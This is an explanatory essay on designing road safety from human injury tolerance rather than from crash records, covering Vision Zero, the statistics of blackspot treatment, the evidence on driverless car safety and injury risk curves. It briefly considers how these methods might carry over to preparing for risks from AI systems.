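# Designing for Safety from Tolerance Limits Rather than Accident History: Roads, Grids, Markets, Institutions and AI

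## What designing from human tolerance means

Designing from tolerance limits means making a system safe by finding out how much its most fragile part can bear, then building the rest so that the system never exceeds that limit. The best-known example is road traffic. In 1997 the Swedish parliament adopted Vision Zero, a policy under which eventually no one should die or be seriously injured on the roads. Its engineering treats the human body as the fragile part, whereas older road safety work mostly started from crash records.

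Suppose two country roads cross at a right angle, with traffic lights, and drivers on a green light pass through at 80 km/h. An engineer using the older method, which relies on accident history, checks the police records and finds eight crashes in eight years, mostly rear-end collisions between cars braking for the lights. The worst injury was a broken wrist. Similar junctions have about as many crashes, so this one isn't a crash cluster (a spot with more recorded crashes than comparable ones), and the money goes elsewhere. If people die there later, the engineer will investigate the cause.

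A second engineer can work without the local records. She lists the crashes that anyone could foresee at such a place, including one in which a driver misses the red light and hits another car in the side, as will happen sooner or later. She works out how fast the cars would meet and compares that speed with what the people inside could withstand without lasting injury. *Vision Zero* (Tingvall and Haworth, 1999) puts the most that a well-designed car can handle in a side impact at 50 km/h. So the junction is dangerous today, even if its record is clean. She can slow the traffic, change the layout so that cars no longer meet at that angle, or carry one road over the other on a bridge.

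### The Swedish decision

The goal of zero road deaths came before most of the theory behind it. On 26 January 1995, Sweden's infrastructure minister asked Claes Tingvall, who had just become director of traffic safety at the Swedish Road Administration, how many road deaths the country should have as its long-term target. In his 2023 memoir *Vision Zero*, which he says is not objective, Tingvall recalls answering "Zero!" to a silent room. The minister, who had worked partly in occupational safety, liked the answer and compared roads with workplaces, where an employer may not trade the lives of staff for profit. That evening, Tingvall's director general told him that a director of traffic safety who talked about zero would probably not stay long.

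A ministry memorandum set out Sweden's Vision Zero policy in early 1997, a government bill followed, and parliament approved it that October. The Swedish Government's *Ett gemensamt ansvar för trafiksäkerheten* (2000), an inquiry into who is responsible for road safety, records the goal in two parts. The first is that, in the long term, no one should die or be seriously injured in road accidents. The second, which matters more for an engineer, is that the design and working of the road system should be adapted to whatever that requires.

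In 1982, Sweden's parliament set the goal of a continuous fall in road deaths and injuries. Belin, Johansson and colleagues (1997) pointed out in *The Vision Zero and its Consequences*, an English extract from the ministry memorandum, that a number which must always fall eventually reaches zero. Vision Zero added an ethical premise: "It can never be ethically acceptable that people are killed or seriously injured" while moving within the road system. Taken literally, this forbids planners from weighing the cost of a new barrier against the monetary value of the deaths and injuries it would prevent. The same memorandum gives the Swedish values then in use as SEK 12.9 million for a death avoided and SEK 2.4 million for a serious injury. Under Vision Zero, Tingvall and Haworth wrote, mobility becomes a function of safety. People may travel only as fast as the roads and vehicles make survivable,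 and must pay for safer ones before they can go faster.

Economists objected to the policy, as did Sweden's state institute for transport research, which called it a suboptimal use of society's resources. The objection is serious because money spent removing the last danger from a quiet lane might save more lives on a busy road or in a hospital, and the premise that every death is unacceptable gives no way to decide which deaths to prevent first. Belin and colleagues declined to say when Sweden would reach the goal or at what cost. In practice, planners may still set some priorities, since Tingvall and Haworth suggested using the amount of traffic to decide which dangerous places matter most. But the dispute is about how much to spend on safety. A planner who puts a monetary value on every life can still use human tolerance to find out where a road is dangerous, so the engineering method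 does not depend on the ethical premise.

### Who answers for a mistake

Before 1997, Swedish traffic law required road users to take the care needed to avoid accidents but placed no such duty on road designers, so the blame for almost any crash fell on a road user. Vision Zero divides responsibility by three rules. First, the designers of the system always have ultimate responsibility for its design, operation and use, and therefore for its level of safety. Second, road users must follow the rules the designers set. Third, if users break those rules through ignorance, unwillingness or inability, or if injuries happen anyway, the designers must take further steps. Tingvall remembers the third rule as so contentious that it was in the draft on some days and out on others.

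In the 1997 bill, "designers" meant the public and private bodies responsible for roads, vehicles and transport services, as well as those that run supporting systems such as driver training, policing and rescue. The 2000 inquiry also included anyone who puts an electrical cabinet next to a road, because the cabinet's shape and position affect what happens to a car that hits it.

The duty was only one of principle, however, and the same inquiry saw no need to back it with legal sanctions. A later Swedish study, *Nollvisionen*, followed the effort between 1997 and 2009 to turn the principle into a formal legal responsibility, and it questions whether the result should count as a failure of implementation. In 2023, Tingvall still complained of a complete lack of road rules for the providers. The three rules did change the designer's brief. If the designer remains responsible when a driver errs,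 it is not enough to say that the driver should have stopped, and the junction has to be designed to cope with a missed red light.

Railways and airlines had long worked from the premise that no accident in the system should cause serious injury. In Swedish figures from the early 1990s, Belin and colleagues counted 5.8 deaths per billion kilometres among car drivers, 0.07 on the state railways and none on commercial airlines. They attributed part of the gap to this premise. The comparison slightly overstates the premise's effect, as they partly acknowledged, because trains and aircraft have professional operators, backed by technical systems that catch their errors, while roads are open to nearly everyone.

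### Safe System and Sustainable Safety

Outside Sweden, Vision Zero is mostly called Safe System. Tingvall moved to Australia in 1998 and presented Vision Zero to the head of the road authority in the state of Victoria, who "immediately hated the whole idea". Someone on the authority's staff then came up with the gentler name. Safe System road design allows for human error and keeps crash forces low enough for the body to survive without serious injury. In *Road Safety Thematic Report*, a review for the European Commission, Aarts (2023) adds a requirement for redundancy, meaning that when one part of the system fails, another should still protect the person.

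Tingvall treats the two names as synonyms. Aarts is rightly more careful, because some governments and cities have adopted "Vision Zero" as a political statement while still mainly telling road users to behave better, without addressing the designers' responsibility or the forces on the body. The name alone is therefore poor evidence that a place designs its roads around human tolerance.

The Dutch developed their own version, Sustainable Safety, separately and slightly earlier. It dates from 1992, led to demonstration projects in 1995, and became a national programme in 1997. *Sustainable Safety 3rd edition* (2018), from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, describes the vision as one that starts from people's competencies, limitations and vulnerabilities. One of its three design principles concerns biomechanics and another psychology, so a road should suit what drivers can notice and understand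 as well as what their bodies can withstand.

### Load, tolerance limit and dose-response

The method relies mainly on three terms. The first, load, is whatever puts stress on the thing that might break. In a crash, the load is the mechanical force on a body, and engineers often use impact speed as a proxy for it. A power line's load is the current running through it, and an office's load is the cases it receives.

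The tolerance limit is the level of load above which harm becomes unacceptable. Somebody has to decide what counts as unacceptable. Under Vision Zero, it means death or an injury from which the victim does not physically recover within a certain time. A bruise, a dented door or a broken wrist that heals within that time does not count.

A dose-response relationship links crash force to injury, just as the size of a dose of poison determines the chance and severity of its effect. An injury risk curve shows how likely a given injury is at each level of crash severity. The risk is near zero for gentle impacts, then climbs and approaches certainty for violent ones. The curve has no natural step, so choosing a tolerance limit also means choosing how much remaining risk to accept. Tingvall and Haworth wrote of a "virtually safe" system, and "virtually" is accurate because some risk remains even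 within the limit.

Belin and colleagues laid a second curve over the first, showing how often crashes of each severity occur. Most crashes are mild and a few are violent. Serious injuries come from the region where the curves overlap, where crashes still happen and bodies already fail. In symbols, if *n*(*s*) is the number of crashes a year at severity *s*, and *r*(*s*) is the chance that a crash of that severity causes a serious injury, the expected number of serious injuries is

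*H* = Σ *n*(*s*) × *r*(*s*), added up over all severities.

A designer can reduce *H* by making collisions rarer or slower, which changes the frequency curve. Seat belts and better car bodies shift the injury risk curve towards higher severities, so the same crash injures the occupants less. Rescue and medical care reduce the harm from the injuries that still occur.

Tingvall and Haworth state the central design rule of Vision Zero: no foreseeable accident should be more severe than a person can tolerate without long-term loss of health. This is stricter than aiming to make *H* small, because it applies to each foreseeable crash separately. A junction where one foreseeable crash could be deadly, such as the side impact at 80 km/h, fails the rule even if the average harm there is low.

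Designing from human tolerance depends on what counts as "foreseeable" and on what the designer may assume. Tingvall and Haworth conceded that a junction might be safe only for people wearing seat belts in reasonably crashworthy cars, and that a road safe for unbelted occupants might be unrealistic. Such assumptions are boundary conditions, and the limit is safe only while they hold. They are hard to reconcile with the third rule of responsibility, because designers are supposed to answer for user errors such as leaving a belt undone. Tingvall and Haworth responded by making the designers responsible for the conditions themselves. They wrote that the vehicle must be able to guarantee that people wear belts, that the driver is sober and that speed stays limited. Until it can, police checks and persuasion are needed.

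### Why a safe junction may have more crashes

In early 1995, before the minister's visit, Tingvall happened to pass a meeting room where a researcher was comparing roundabouts with conventional junctions. As he recalls it, roundabouts cut a car occupant's risk of death by more than 90% but had little or no effect on crashes with only minor injuries. He is remembering figures from someone else's talk, and they don't cover pedestrians or cyclists. He calls the comparison perhaps the biggest eye-opener of his career, because the result was explained by the speeds and angles at which cars met, combined with what a car body can absorb, and not by the number of crashes.

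Traffic lights have cars cross at different times, so few collide while everyone obeys the lights, but they don't slow a driver who misses a red. A roundabout makes every driver slow down and turn, so cars meet at a shallow angle. Drivers may misjudge gaps there quite often, but the resulting collisions tend to cause only minor damage, such as a broken headlamp. A moving car's energy grows with the square of its speed, so a car at 80 km/h has about seven times as much energy as the same car at 30 km/h.

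Suppose the junction with lights has one crash a year, with an average 10% chance of serious injury, while a roundabout in its place would have four crashes a year, each with a 0.5% chance. The junction with lights would produce a serious injury about once in ten years and the roundabout about once in fifty, but an engineer who counted collisions would prefer the lights. He might also see no serious injury to warn him, since with these figures the junction with lights has roughly a 43% chance of going eight years without one.

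Belin and colleagues concluded that Vision Zero can accept accidents that do no serious harm to health. They also gave a practical reason, using the example of a car that leaves the road without hitting another vehicle. Such crashes have many causes (ice, sleep or a wasp in the car, say), but only a few well-defined things injure the person inside. A designer who works on the injury therefore has far fewer things to deal with, and they change little from one road to the next. The second engineer at the junction does still rely on the past, because her knowledge of what a body can take came from crashes and tests elsewhere. That knowledge applies to a junction with no history because the people who will use it have much the same bodies as everyone else.

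This makes the method attractive to anyone who has to prepare for a danger before it has left much of a record. AI planners may be in that position if the recorded incidents are few or involved systems no longer in use. A road engineer with no usable crash data can design from what the human body can tolerate. A grid operator, stock exchange, benefits office or court would need an equivalent, which means identifying a load that AI could increase and the level of that load beyond which the harm is unacceptable. Do grids, markets, offices and courts have such limits, and are they stable enough and well enough understood to guide preparation for AI?

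## How safety work based on crash records operates and when it fails

The engineer who checked the police records at the country junction was using blackspot (crash cluster) treatment, the standard way to improve roads from their accident history. A road authority counts the crashes at each place, ranks the places, treats the worst and compares the crashes before and after.

A road authority needs rules for where a place begins and ends and for how many crashes are too many. *State-of-the-art approaches to road accident black spot management* (Elvik, 2007) compared the rules in eight European countries, and no two were the same. Norway listed any stretch of up to 100 metres with at least four injury accidents in five years. Denmark also tested whether chance could explain the count. If similar roundabouts average 2.8 accidents in five years, a roundabout with five would not qualify, because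 chance alone would produce five or more about 15% of the time and the Danish rule allowed only 5%. Flanders gave one point for each slight injury, three for each serious injury and five for each death, and classed a place as dangerous at 15 points. A place with two deaths and one serious injury in three years would score 13 and not be listed.

Engineers then look for something the crashes have in common and visit the place. If they find a cause they can treat, they propose a remedy; otherwise they usually dismiss the place as a false alarm. Norway decided which places to study first by comparing the cost of accidents at each one with the normal cost at similar places. After carrying out a remedy, the authority counts crashes again to see whether it helped.

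### Regression to the mean

A junction that averages two crashes a year over the long run will, by chance alone, have six or more in about 1.7% of years. An authority with 1,000 such junctions would therefore find about 17 with six or more crashes each year and put them at the top of its list. The following year, those 17 would average two crashes again, even if the authority changed nothing. If it had resurfaced them in the meantime, a drop from six crashes to two at one junction would make it seem that the new surface prevents two-thirds of crashes.

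This effect is called regression to the mean, and it is large in real data. Elvik found that one-kilometre sections of Norwegian national roads with four accidents in one year averaged 2.2 the next, while sections with one accident averaged 0.35. Repairs can hardly explain the second drop, since few authorities would rebuild a kilometre of road over a single accident. Sections with no accidents in the first year averaged slightly above zero in the next.

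Chance variation in accident counts can also lead engineers to the wrong sites. Elvik invented a population of 1,000 sites with known true averages, including 50 dangerous sites that averaged four accidents each. Selecting every site with four or more recorded accidents identified 66 sites, only 28 of them dangerous. The other 38 had reached the threshold by chance, and 22 dangerous sites were missed because their counts happened to fall below it. Lowering the threshold to one accident identified 364 sites and still missed one dangerous site.

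For decades, authorities reported large benefits from blackspot treatment based on simple before-and-after comparisons. Elvik (1997) re-examined the evidence in *Evaluations of Road Accident Blackspot Treatment*, which covered 36 studies according to *Redesigning Black Spots in Traffic*, a later evaluation of the Flemish programme. Studies that had no controls found 55% fewer injury accidents after treatment. Those that controlled for regression to the mean, long-term trends and the movement of accidents to other places found no effect. Elvik later called the claims for blackspot treatment "totally unsubstantiated".

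That conclusion concerns only the evidence, and rebuilding a bad junction may still help. A careless correction can also hide a real benefit, as Elvik showed with his invented sites. He assumed a treatment that cut accidents by 21%, but the simple comparison gave an estimate of 43%. When he used untreated sites from the same list as a comparison group, the estimate dropped to 4%. The untreated sites were all false alarms, so their accident counts fell back toward normal more than those of the treated sites did.

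### The empirical Bayes correction

A better correction is empirical Bayes, which the engineer Ezra Hauer developed for road safety. It combines a place's own record with the record of similar places:

estimate = *w* × *μ* + (1 − *w*) × *x*, where *w* = 1 / (1 + *kμ*)

Here *x* is the number of crashes at the place, *μ* is the average at similar places over the same period, and *k* measures how much those places really differ. The weight *w* is the share of the variation in crash counts between places that comes from chance. If similar places were all equally dangerous, *k* would be 0, *w* would be 1, and the authority should ignore a junction's own record. The more the places really differ, the more seriously the authority should take a junction's bad record.

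If *μ* = 2 and *k* = 0.5 for the junction with six crashes, then *w* = 1 / (1 + 0.5 × 2) = 0.5, and the estimate is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 4 crashes a year.

The earlier example assumed that the junction's true average was known, so its crash count fell back to two rather than four. A real authority knows only that the junction had six crashes and that similar junctions average two. Some junctions with that record are ordinary ones that had a bad year, and others are more dangerous. The formula's estimate of four is the average across both kinds. It can be wrong for any one junction, but an authority with a hundred such junctions should expect about 400 crashes next year without treatment, and should judge its work against 400 instead of 600.

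Hauer, Harwood and colleagues, in *Estimating Safety by the Empirical Bayes Method*, explain that the correction matters whenever a place's accident history is connected with the reason for estimating its safety, as it always is in blackspot treatment. The method also makes estimates more precise when a place has only two or three years of records. On Elvik's invented sites, it gave an estimated benefit of 14%, which is still too low but closer than either of the other comparisons. North American authorities used the method widely by 2007, but all 17 European countries that Elvik (2010) surveyed still used simpler and less reliable methods to find dangerous places.

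### What crash records do well

With these corrections, crash records can still reveal hazards that a designer working from tolerance limits would miss. Vision Zero's design rule covers every foreseeable accident, so somebody has to foresee each one. In Elvik's invented example of good practice, a place has eight accidents, and five involve pedestrians where one would be normal. Most happen on a wet road and several after dark. Analysts then compare the place with a similar one that has a clean record, without knowing which is which. They find that the place with the accidents has about half the grip when wet, poorer sight lines and a bar nearby. A designer could have worked out that a car at traffic speed would kill a pedestrian, but perhaps not that this stretch of road was slippery or that people crossed it after drinking.

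*Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a short item on the car news site AutoSpies, describes two recent recalls of Waymo's driverless taxis. One followed a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. The car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car rolled forward into another vehicle. Few engineers would probably have listed that failure in advance. The other recall followed eleven incidents in closed motorway lanes, none of which caused a collision or an injury, so a good incident record can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt.

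Injury risk curves also draw on crash records. Aarts considers blackspot treatment quite an effective way to start where a country has many crashes in the same few places, a more favorable view than Elvik's evaluations support. She adds that it works less well once the clusters are few and move around the network from year to year.

### Too few events to count

A safe system produces few accidents, and a new one may have had none yet. Suppose each trial, such as a journey or a mile travelled, has a probability *p* of ending in serious harm. The chance of *n* trials without serious harm is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. So after *n* such trials, an analyst can be 95% confident only that the rate of serious harm is below about 3/*n*.

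The same rule applies to records measured in years. The country junction's eight years without a serious injury rule out only rates above about three in eight years, so serious injuries could still happen there every two years and eight months, on average. The usual estimate, events divided by trials, would be zero. *Estimating rate of occurrence of rare events with empirical bayes* (Quigley, Bedford and Walls, 2007), a paper on railways, calls such estimates overly optimistic.

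In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that of American drivers. The American rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover the distance.

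Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer, because the analyst must distinguish a very low death rate from a slightly lower one. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if driverless cars really had 20% fewer deaths per mile, the fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take 500 years, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by themselves at that point. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving alone and would need other methods, such as simulation, along with rules that regulators could revise as they learned more.

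Ten years later, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has come close to 275 million miles but is nowhere near 11 billion. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers in the same cities, adjusted for the areas where its cars drive most. By its count, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death, or about three of these serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. These figures include every crash in which a Waymo car hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault.

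The difference between three and 58 is far too large to be luck, and outside researchers have found something similar. *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, a ConsumerAffairs article, reports on a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Their rate of crashes that a person would normally report to the police was 68% lower overall but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers could calculate these rates only because Waymo voluntarily discloses its mileage, which other companies don't have to do.

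Crash counts are misleading without the number of miles driven. The *Los Angeles Times*, in *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), found that Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, as the company put more cars on the road. Of the 186 crashes reported so far in 2026, 82 happened while the Waymo was standing still.

Kalra and Paddock's problem remains for deaths, which are too few to show on their own whether Waymo's cars are safer than people. Waymo's published comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. At the American average of 2013, about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles, and a fleet exactly that dangerous would still have a one-in-twenty chance of none. The Los Angeles Times lists three fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars, one of them since June, though Waymo did not appear to be at fault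 in any. The good record on serious injuries makes it likely that the cars are safer, but that record comes from particular conditions. Quartz (2026) points out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, and Waymo's human benchmark leaves out motorways.

### Records of a system that has changed

Those 271 million miles weren't all driven by the same system, either. AutoSpies puts the current fleet at 4,488 vehicles running two generations of Waymo's system. The company can change the software on all of them remotely, as it did after the crash at the police-controlled junction. If that repair works, the earlier frequency of the mistake no longer applies. The repair may also have introduced a new mistake that could not have appeared in the old miles. The human benchmark changes too. The American rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in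 2013, partly because cars improved.

On roads, this change is usually slow enough for crash records to remain useful. A junction tends to keep its shape for decades, so three to five years of crashes help predict the next year's. AI models change much faster. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, found in 2026 that a leading model had stayed in the lead for a median of about seven weeks. If a new model causes no serious incident in seven weeks, by which time another has probably overtaken it, the 3/*n* rule excludes only incident rates above about one every 16 days.

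Many people keep using a model after it loses the lead, so its record keeps some value. But several kinds of incident rate stop applying when users switch to a newer model. The share of answers with a certain error is specific to the model that produced them. The share of attempted frauds or break-ins that succeed depends on what the model can do, and a low figure in the past may only mean that earlier models weren't capable enough. The number of applications or complaints that people send with AI's help depends on how cheap and easy sending them has become, so last year's count is a poor guide to next year's.

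Engineers might be able to use the records of earlier models, as empirical Bayes uses the records of similar junctions. Manufacturers do this with physical products. In *Empirical Bayes Estimates of Development Reliability for One Shot Devices*, Quigley, Bedford and Walls draw on similar systems already in use to estimate the reliability of a design that has no test data yet, then adjust the estimate as the first few results arrive. They apply this method to designs that evolved from earlier ones.

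Borrowing data from predecessors is less reliable for AI models. If each model differs greatly from the last, *k* is large and the formula gives little weight to the predecessors, so the estimate depends mostly on the new model's own record, which is nearly empty. With *μ* = 2 and *k* = 4, for example, the predecessors' weight falls from a half to a ninth. The formula also assumes that the new case belongs to a group of similar cases. That is reasonable for road junctions, but successive AI models tend to become more capable, and an average over the earlier ones will underestimate any risk that grows with capability.

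When systems change, the knowledge that remains most useful is how a failure happened and whom or what institutions it harmed. For example, a machine may stop following an instruction once it can no longer detect the person who gave it. Every later system is worth testing for this failure, even though nobody can say how often a new one will have it. Knowledge of those harmed also carries over, because a pedestrian hit at 50 km/h suffers much the same forces whether a person, last year's software or this year's software was driving.

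## How human tolerance to impact is measured

The harm in a crash depends on how much the body's velocity changes, how long the change takes and which part of the body takes the force, rather than on speed alone. Engineers call the change of velocity delta-v. A body that slows steadily from speed *v* to a stop over a distance *d* decelerates at *v*²/2*d*. A belted driver who hits a wall at 50 km/h might stop over 60 centimetres, mostly because the front of the car crumples. She would decelerate at about 16 times the acceleration of gravity, or 16 g, for less than a tenth of a second. If she wore no belt and her head stopped within five centimetres against a hard dashboard, it would undergo nearly 200 g. The harm also depends on the area that takes the force. A belt spreads the force over the ribs and pelvis, while a steering column concentrates it on a small part of the chest.

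Delta-v is the change in velocity during a crash, and it depends on the masses involved as well as their speeds. When two equally heavy cars meet head-on at 50 km/h each, both stop, and each has a delta-v of 50 km/h. If one car weighs twice as much as the other, it pushes the lighter one backwards, and the delta-v is about 67 km/h for the lighter car and 33 km/h for the heavier one. A car hardly slows when it hits a pedestrian, who takes on much of its speed and then hits the ground.

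Doecke (2023), in *The relationship between speed and the risk of serious injury*, distinguishes travel speed (before anyone brakes), impact speed (at the moment of contact) and delta-v (the change in velocity during the crash). He found that head-on crashes are more dangerous at a given speed partly because more of the travel speed turns into delta-v. Delta-v predicts injury best of the three, but a road authority can only set limits on travel speed. Risk curves based on impact speed are a compromise between the two.

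### Volunteers, cadavers, dummies and real crashes

Two Americans did much to start the field. Hugh De Haven survived a plane crash while training as a pilot in the First World War, and wanted to know why he had lived. In 1942 he published a study of people who had survived falls of roughly 15 to 45 metres, and argued that they lived because of how their bodies landed and how far the surface gave way. John Stapp, an air force doctor, experimented on himself, and in December 1954 he rode a rocket sled to just over 1,000 km/h and stopped in about 1.4 seconds. Blood vessels in his eyes burst, but he recovered. His delta-v was about twenty times that of the driver who hits a wall at 50 km/h, but his average deceleration, around 20 g, was only slightly higher than hers.

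Researchers can test volunteers only at forces that don't injure them, so they use cadavers to find the forces at which bones and organs fail. Cadavers are imperfect substitutes for living people because dead muscles don't brace, dead tissue doesn't swell, and many donors were old. Crash-test dummies have sensors that record forces and accelerations, and researchers convert these readings into a risk of injury using cadaver results and other injury data. *Proposed Speed Limits for the 2030 Motor Vehicle* (Rizzi, Boström and colleagues), a consensus of Swedish road safety experts, cites one series of car crash tests in which the risk of serious injury rose from 15% at 64 km/h to 59% at 80 km/h and 78% at 90 km/h.

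No laboratory can reproduce the variety of people and collisions on real roads, so other researchers investigate crashes. The German In-Depth Accident Study sends teams to about 1,000 crashes a year in each of two areas, around Dresden and Hanover. They record up to 3,500 details of each crash, then reconstruct it to estimate the speeds. When a car hits a pedestrian, investigators can estimate its speed from how far it threw the person. Many newer cars also carry event data recorders, which store the car's speed just before a crash and leave investigators much less to estimate.

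Researchers must also grade the injuries. Most use the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (currently untreatable), and classify each person by their worst injury. "Serious" usually means level 3 or above, written MAIS3+, such as a broken thigh bone. The scale mainly reflects the threat to life, so it fits Vision Zero's definition of harm only loosely. For example, whiplash is a level 1 injury but can last for years. Rizzi and colleagues put the risk of long-term symptoms at 10% for a delta-v of only 15 km/h.

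### Fitting an injury risk curve

An investigator's data consist of a speed for each person and a yes or no for the injury. Researchers usually turn them into a smooth curve with a logistic formula:

*p*(*v*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b*(*v* − *v*₅₀)))

Here *p* is the probability of the injury at impact speed *v*, *v*₅₀ is the speed at which that probability reaches 50%, and *b* sets the steepness. The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, meaning the chance of the injury divided by the chance of escaping it. The natural logarithm of the odds is *b*(*v* − *v*₅₀), which is a straight line in *v*, so two points determine it.

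*The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality* (Hussain, Feng and colleagues, 2019) is the largest synthesis for pedestrians and combines 20 studies from six countries. Fifteen of the studies dealt with deaths and covered 36,138 pedestrians, although 32,614 of those came from one Japanese study. Hussain and colleagues estimated the risk of death at 5% for an impact at 30 km/h and 50% at 59 km/h. At 5% the log odds are ln(0.05/0.95), or −2.94, and at 50% they are zero. The log odds therefore rise by 2.94 over 29 km/h, a slope *b* of about 0.10 per km/h.

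The formula fitted to these two points closely reproduces the rest of the published curve. It gives 10% at 37 km/h, 29% at 50 km/h and 89% at 80 km/h, compared with the 10%, 29% and 90% that Hussain and colleagues report. A slope of 0.10 also means each extra km/h multiplies the odds of death by e^0.10, or about 1.11, which matches the 11% increase they found.

Car occupants have a belt, an airbag and a crumpling bonnet, so their risk curve lies further to the right. Doecke, Baldock and colleagues (2020), in *Impact speed and the risk of serious injury in vehicle crashes*, used data from event data recorders in 1,274 American vehicles. In head-on crashes, the risk of serious injury was 1% at 28 km/h, 10% at 53 km/h and 50% at 76 km/h. These speeds are half the closing speed of the two cars. The three points also lie on a logistic curve, with a slope of just under 0.10. The risk reached 1%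 at 51 km/h in side impacts, and at 64 km/h when a car's front hit something other than an oncoming vehicle.

### Why older curves overstated the risk

According to older studies, a pedestrian hit at 60 km/h had an 80–90% chance of dying. Rosén, Stigson and Sander (2011), in *Literature review of pedestrian fatality risk*, found that every paper written before 2000 used data heavily biased towards severe and fatal injuries, and therefore overestimated the risk. Less biased research put the risk at 60 km/h closer to 20%.

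The bias arises because investigators hear about deaths but may never hear about minor injuries. Suppose cars hit 100 pedestrians at the same speed and ten die. If investigators record every death but only a quarter of the survivors, they have ten deaths among about 32 people, and the risk appears to be 31% instead of 10%. If they record the same proportions at every speed, the recorded odds of death are always four times the true odds. This adds ln 4, or 1.39, to the log odds at every speed, so the curve keeps its slope but moves about 14 km/h to the left.

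Researchers usually correct for under-recorded survivors by giving more weight to those in the sample. Tefft (2011), in *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death*, did this with 422 American crashes from the 1990s. Deaths made up 15.6% of his sample but 8.3% of comparable crashes nationwide. Weighting raised the estimated speed at which the risk of death reached 10% from 31 km/h to 37 km/h. National figures also miss some minor crashes. When Tefft assumed that the true number of people with minor or no injuries was 50% higher than reported, and the number with incapacitating injuries 10% higher, the estimate rose to 42 km/h.

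Only five of the 20 studies in Hussain and colleagues' synthesis used such weights. Those five gave an odds ratio of 1.09 per km/h instead of 1.11, so Hussain and colleagues doubted that weighting was clearly needed. But an odds ratio measures the curve's slope, and selective recording can shift the curve a long way without changing its slope. Their curve probably overstates the risk from modern cars. It gives a 42% chance of death at 56 km/h, compared with 10% in recent German data. Better car fronts and medical care may explain part of the gap.

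Estimates of the speed at which a pedestrian's risk of death reaches 10% differ widely. The lowest in the table below comes from a 2005 model that Australia and New Zealand adopted, according to Jurewicz. The newest American estimate comes from Monfort and Mueller's 2024 study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*. They also cite the German figure.

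| Estimate | Impact speed at 10% risk of death |
|---|---|
| 2005 model described by Jurewicz | 30 km/h |
| Hussain and colleagues, studies from 1980 to 2017 | 37 km/h |
| Tefft, American crashes, 1994–1998 | 37 km/h |
| Monfort and Mueller, American crashes, 2015–2022 | 50 km/h |
| German crashes, 1999–2020 | 56 km/h |

Missing data can also make fast crashes look safer than they are. Lubbe, Jeppsson and colleagues (2024), in *Injury risk curves to guide safe speed limits on Swedish roads*, used the German database, which leaves out crashes where nobody appears to be hurt. Because most of those happen at low speed, leaving them out makes low speeds look too dangerous and the fitted curve too flat. For a car struck on the side where the occupant sits, the flat curve reached a 10% risk of serious injury only at 140 km/h. When Lubbe and colleagues added an estimate of the missing crashes, the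 figure fell to 70 km/h, so an authority that relied on the uncorrected curve would allow twice the impact speed. A weakness of the correction is that it assumes a particular mathematical shape for the unrecorded crashes.

### Age and the height of the vehicle

The curves so far average over many people and vehicles. Monfort and Mueller measured how far individual cases depart from the average, using 202 crashes in which the front of a car, SUV or pickup truck hit someone aged 16 or over. Across the whole sample, the risk of serious injury reached 10% at 24 km/h and 50% at 49 km/h.

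The risk of serious injury at a given speed rises substantially with age. In Monfort and Mueller's formula, each extra year of age adds 0.029 to the log odds of serious injury and each extra km/h adds 0.091, for a vehicle of average height. Being 40 years older therefore raises the risk as much as being hit about 13 km/h faster. With the other factors at their averages, the formula gives a 10% risk at about 28 km/h for a 30-year-old and 15 km/h for a 70-year-old. Tefft found a similar difference in older data, with a 70-year-old facing the same risk of death as a 30-year-old hit about 17 km/h faster.

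Vehicle height matters most at higher speeds. Monfort and Mueller measured the height of the bonnet's front edge, which was 75 cm on the median car in their sample and 109 cm on the median pickup. A tall front hits an adult directly in the torso, above the centre of gravity, and is more likely to throw the person forward into the vehicle's path. At the sample's average speed of 43 km/h, the risk of serious injury was 29% at the median car's height and 60% at the pickup's. At 56 km/h, the risks were 52% and 91%. The estimated risk of death at the average speed also rose, from 2.7% to 12%, but with so few crashes in the sample, that difference could be due to chance.

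Vehicle height made little difference at low speeds. The risk of serious injury reached 10% at 25 km/h for the car and 23 km/h for the pickup. If a designer keeps impacts that slow, the types of vehicles people buy matter little, but pedestrians' ages still matter, because a limit based on the average adult leaves older people with far more than a 10% risk. Neither Monfort and Mueller's curves nor Tefft's include young children.

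The same problem exists inside cars. Lubbe and colleagues' figures apply to people aged about 44, and they wrote that safe speeds for 80-year-olds would be substantially lower. They suggest that if technology cannot close the gap, even an age limit for car occupants might be better than the present situation. Much lower speed limits would also protect older people without keeping them out of cars.

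### Choosing an acceptable risk

An injury risk curve rises gradually with impact speed, without a natural threshold. A particular bone may break at a fairly definite force, but people's bones differ, and two crashes at the same speed can put very different forces on them. On Hussain and colleagues' curve, one extra km/h raises the risk of death by about half a percentage point at 30 km/h and two and a half points at 59 km/h.

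The level of risk a designer accepts can matter more than the biomechanics. On Doecke and colleagues' risk curve for head-on crashes, accepting a 10% risk of serious injury allows an impact at 53 km/h, while accepting 1% allows only 28 km/h. It also matters which injuries are counted. Lubbe and colleagues put a 10% risk of serious injury in a head-on crash at 75 km/h, but the speed falls to 25 km/h if moderate injuries are included.

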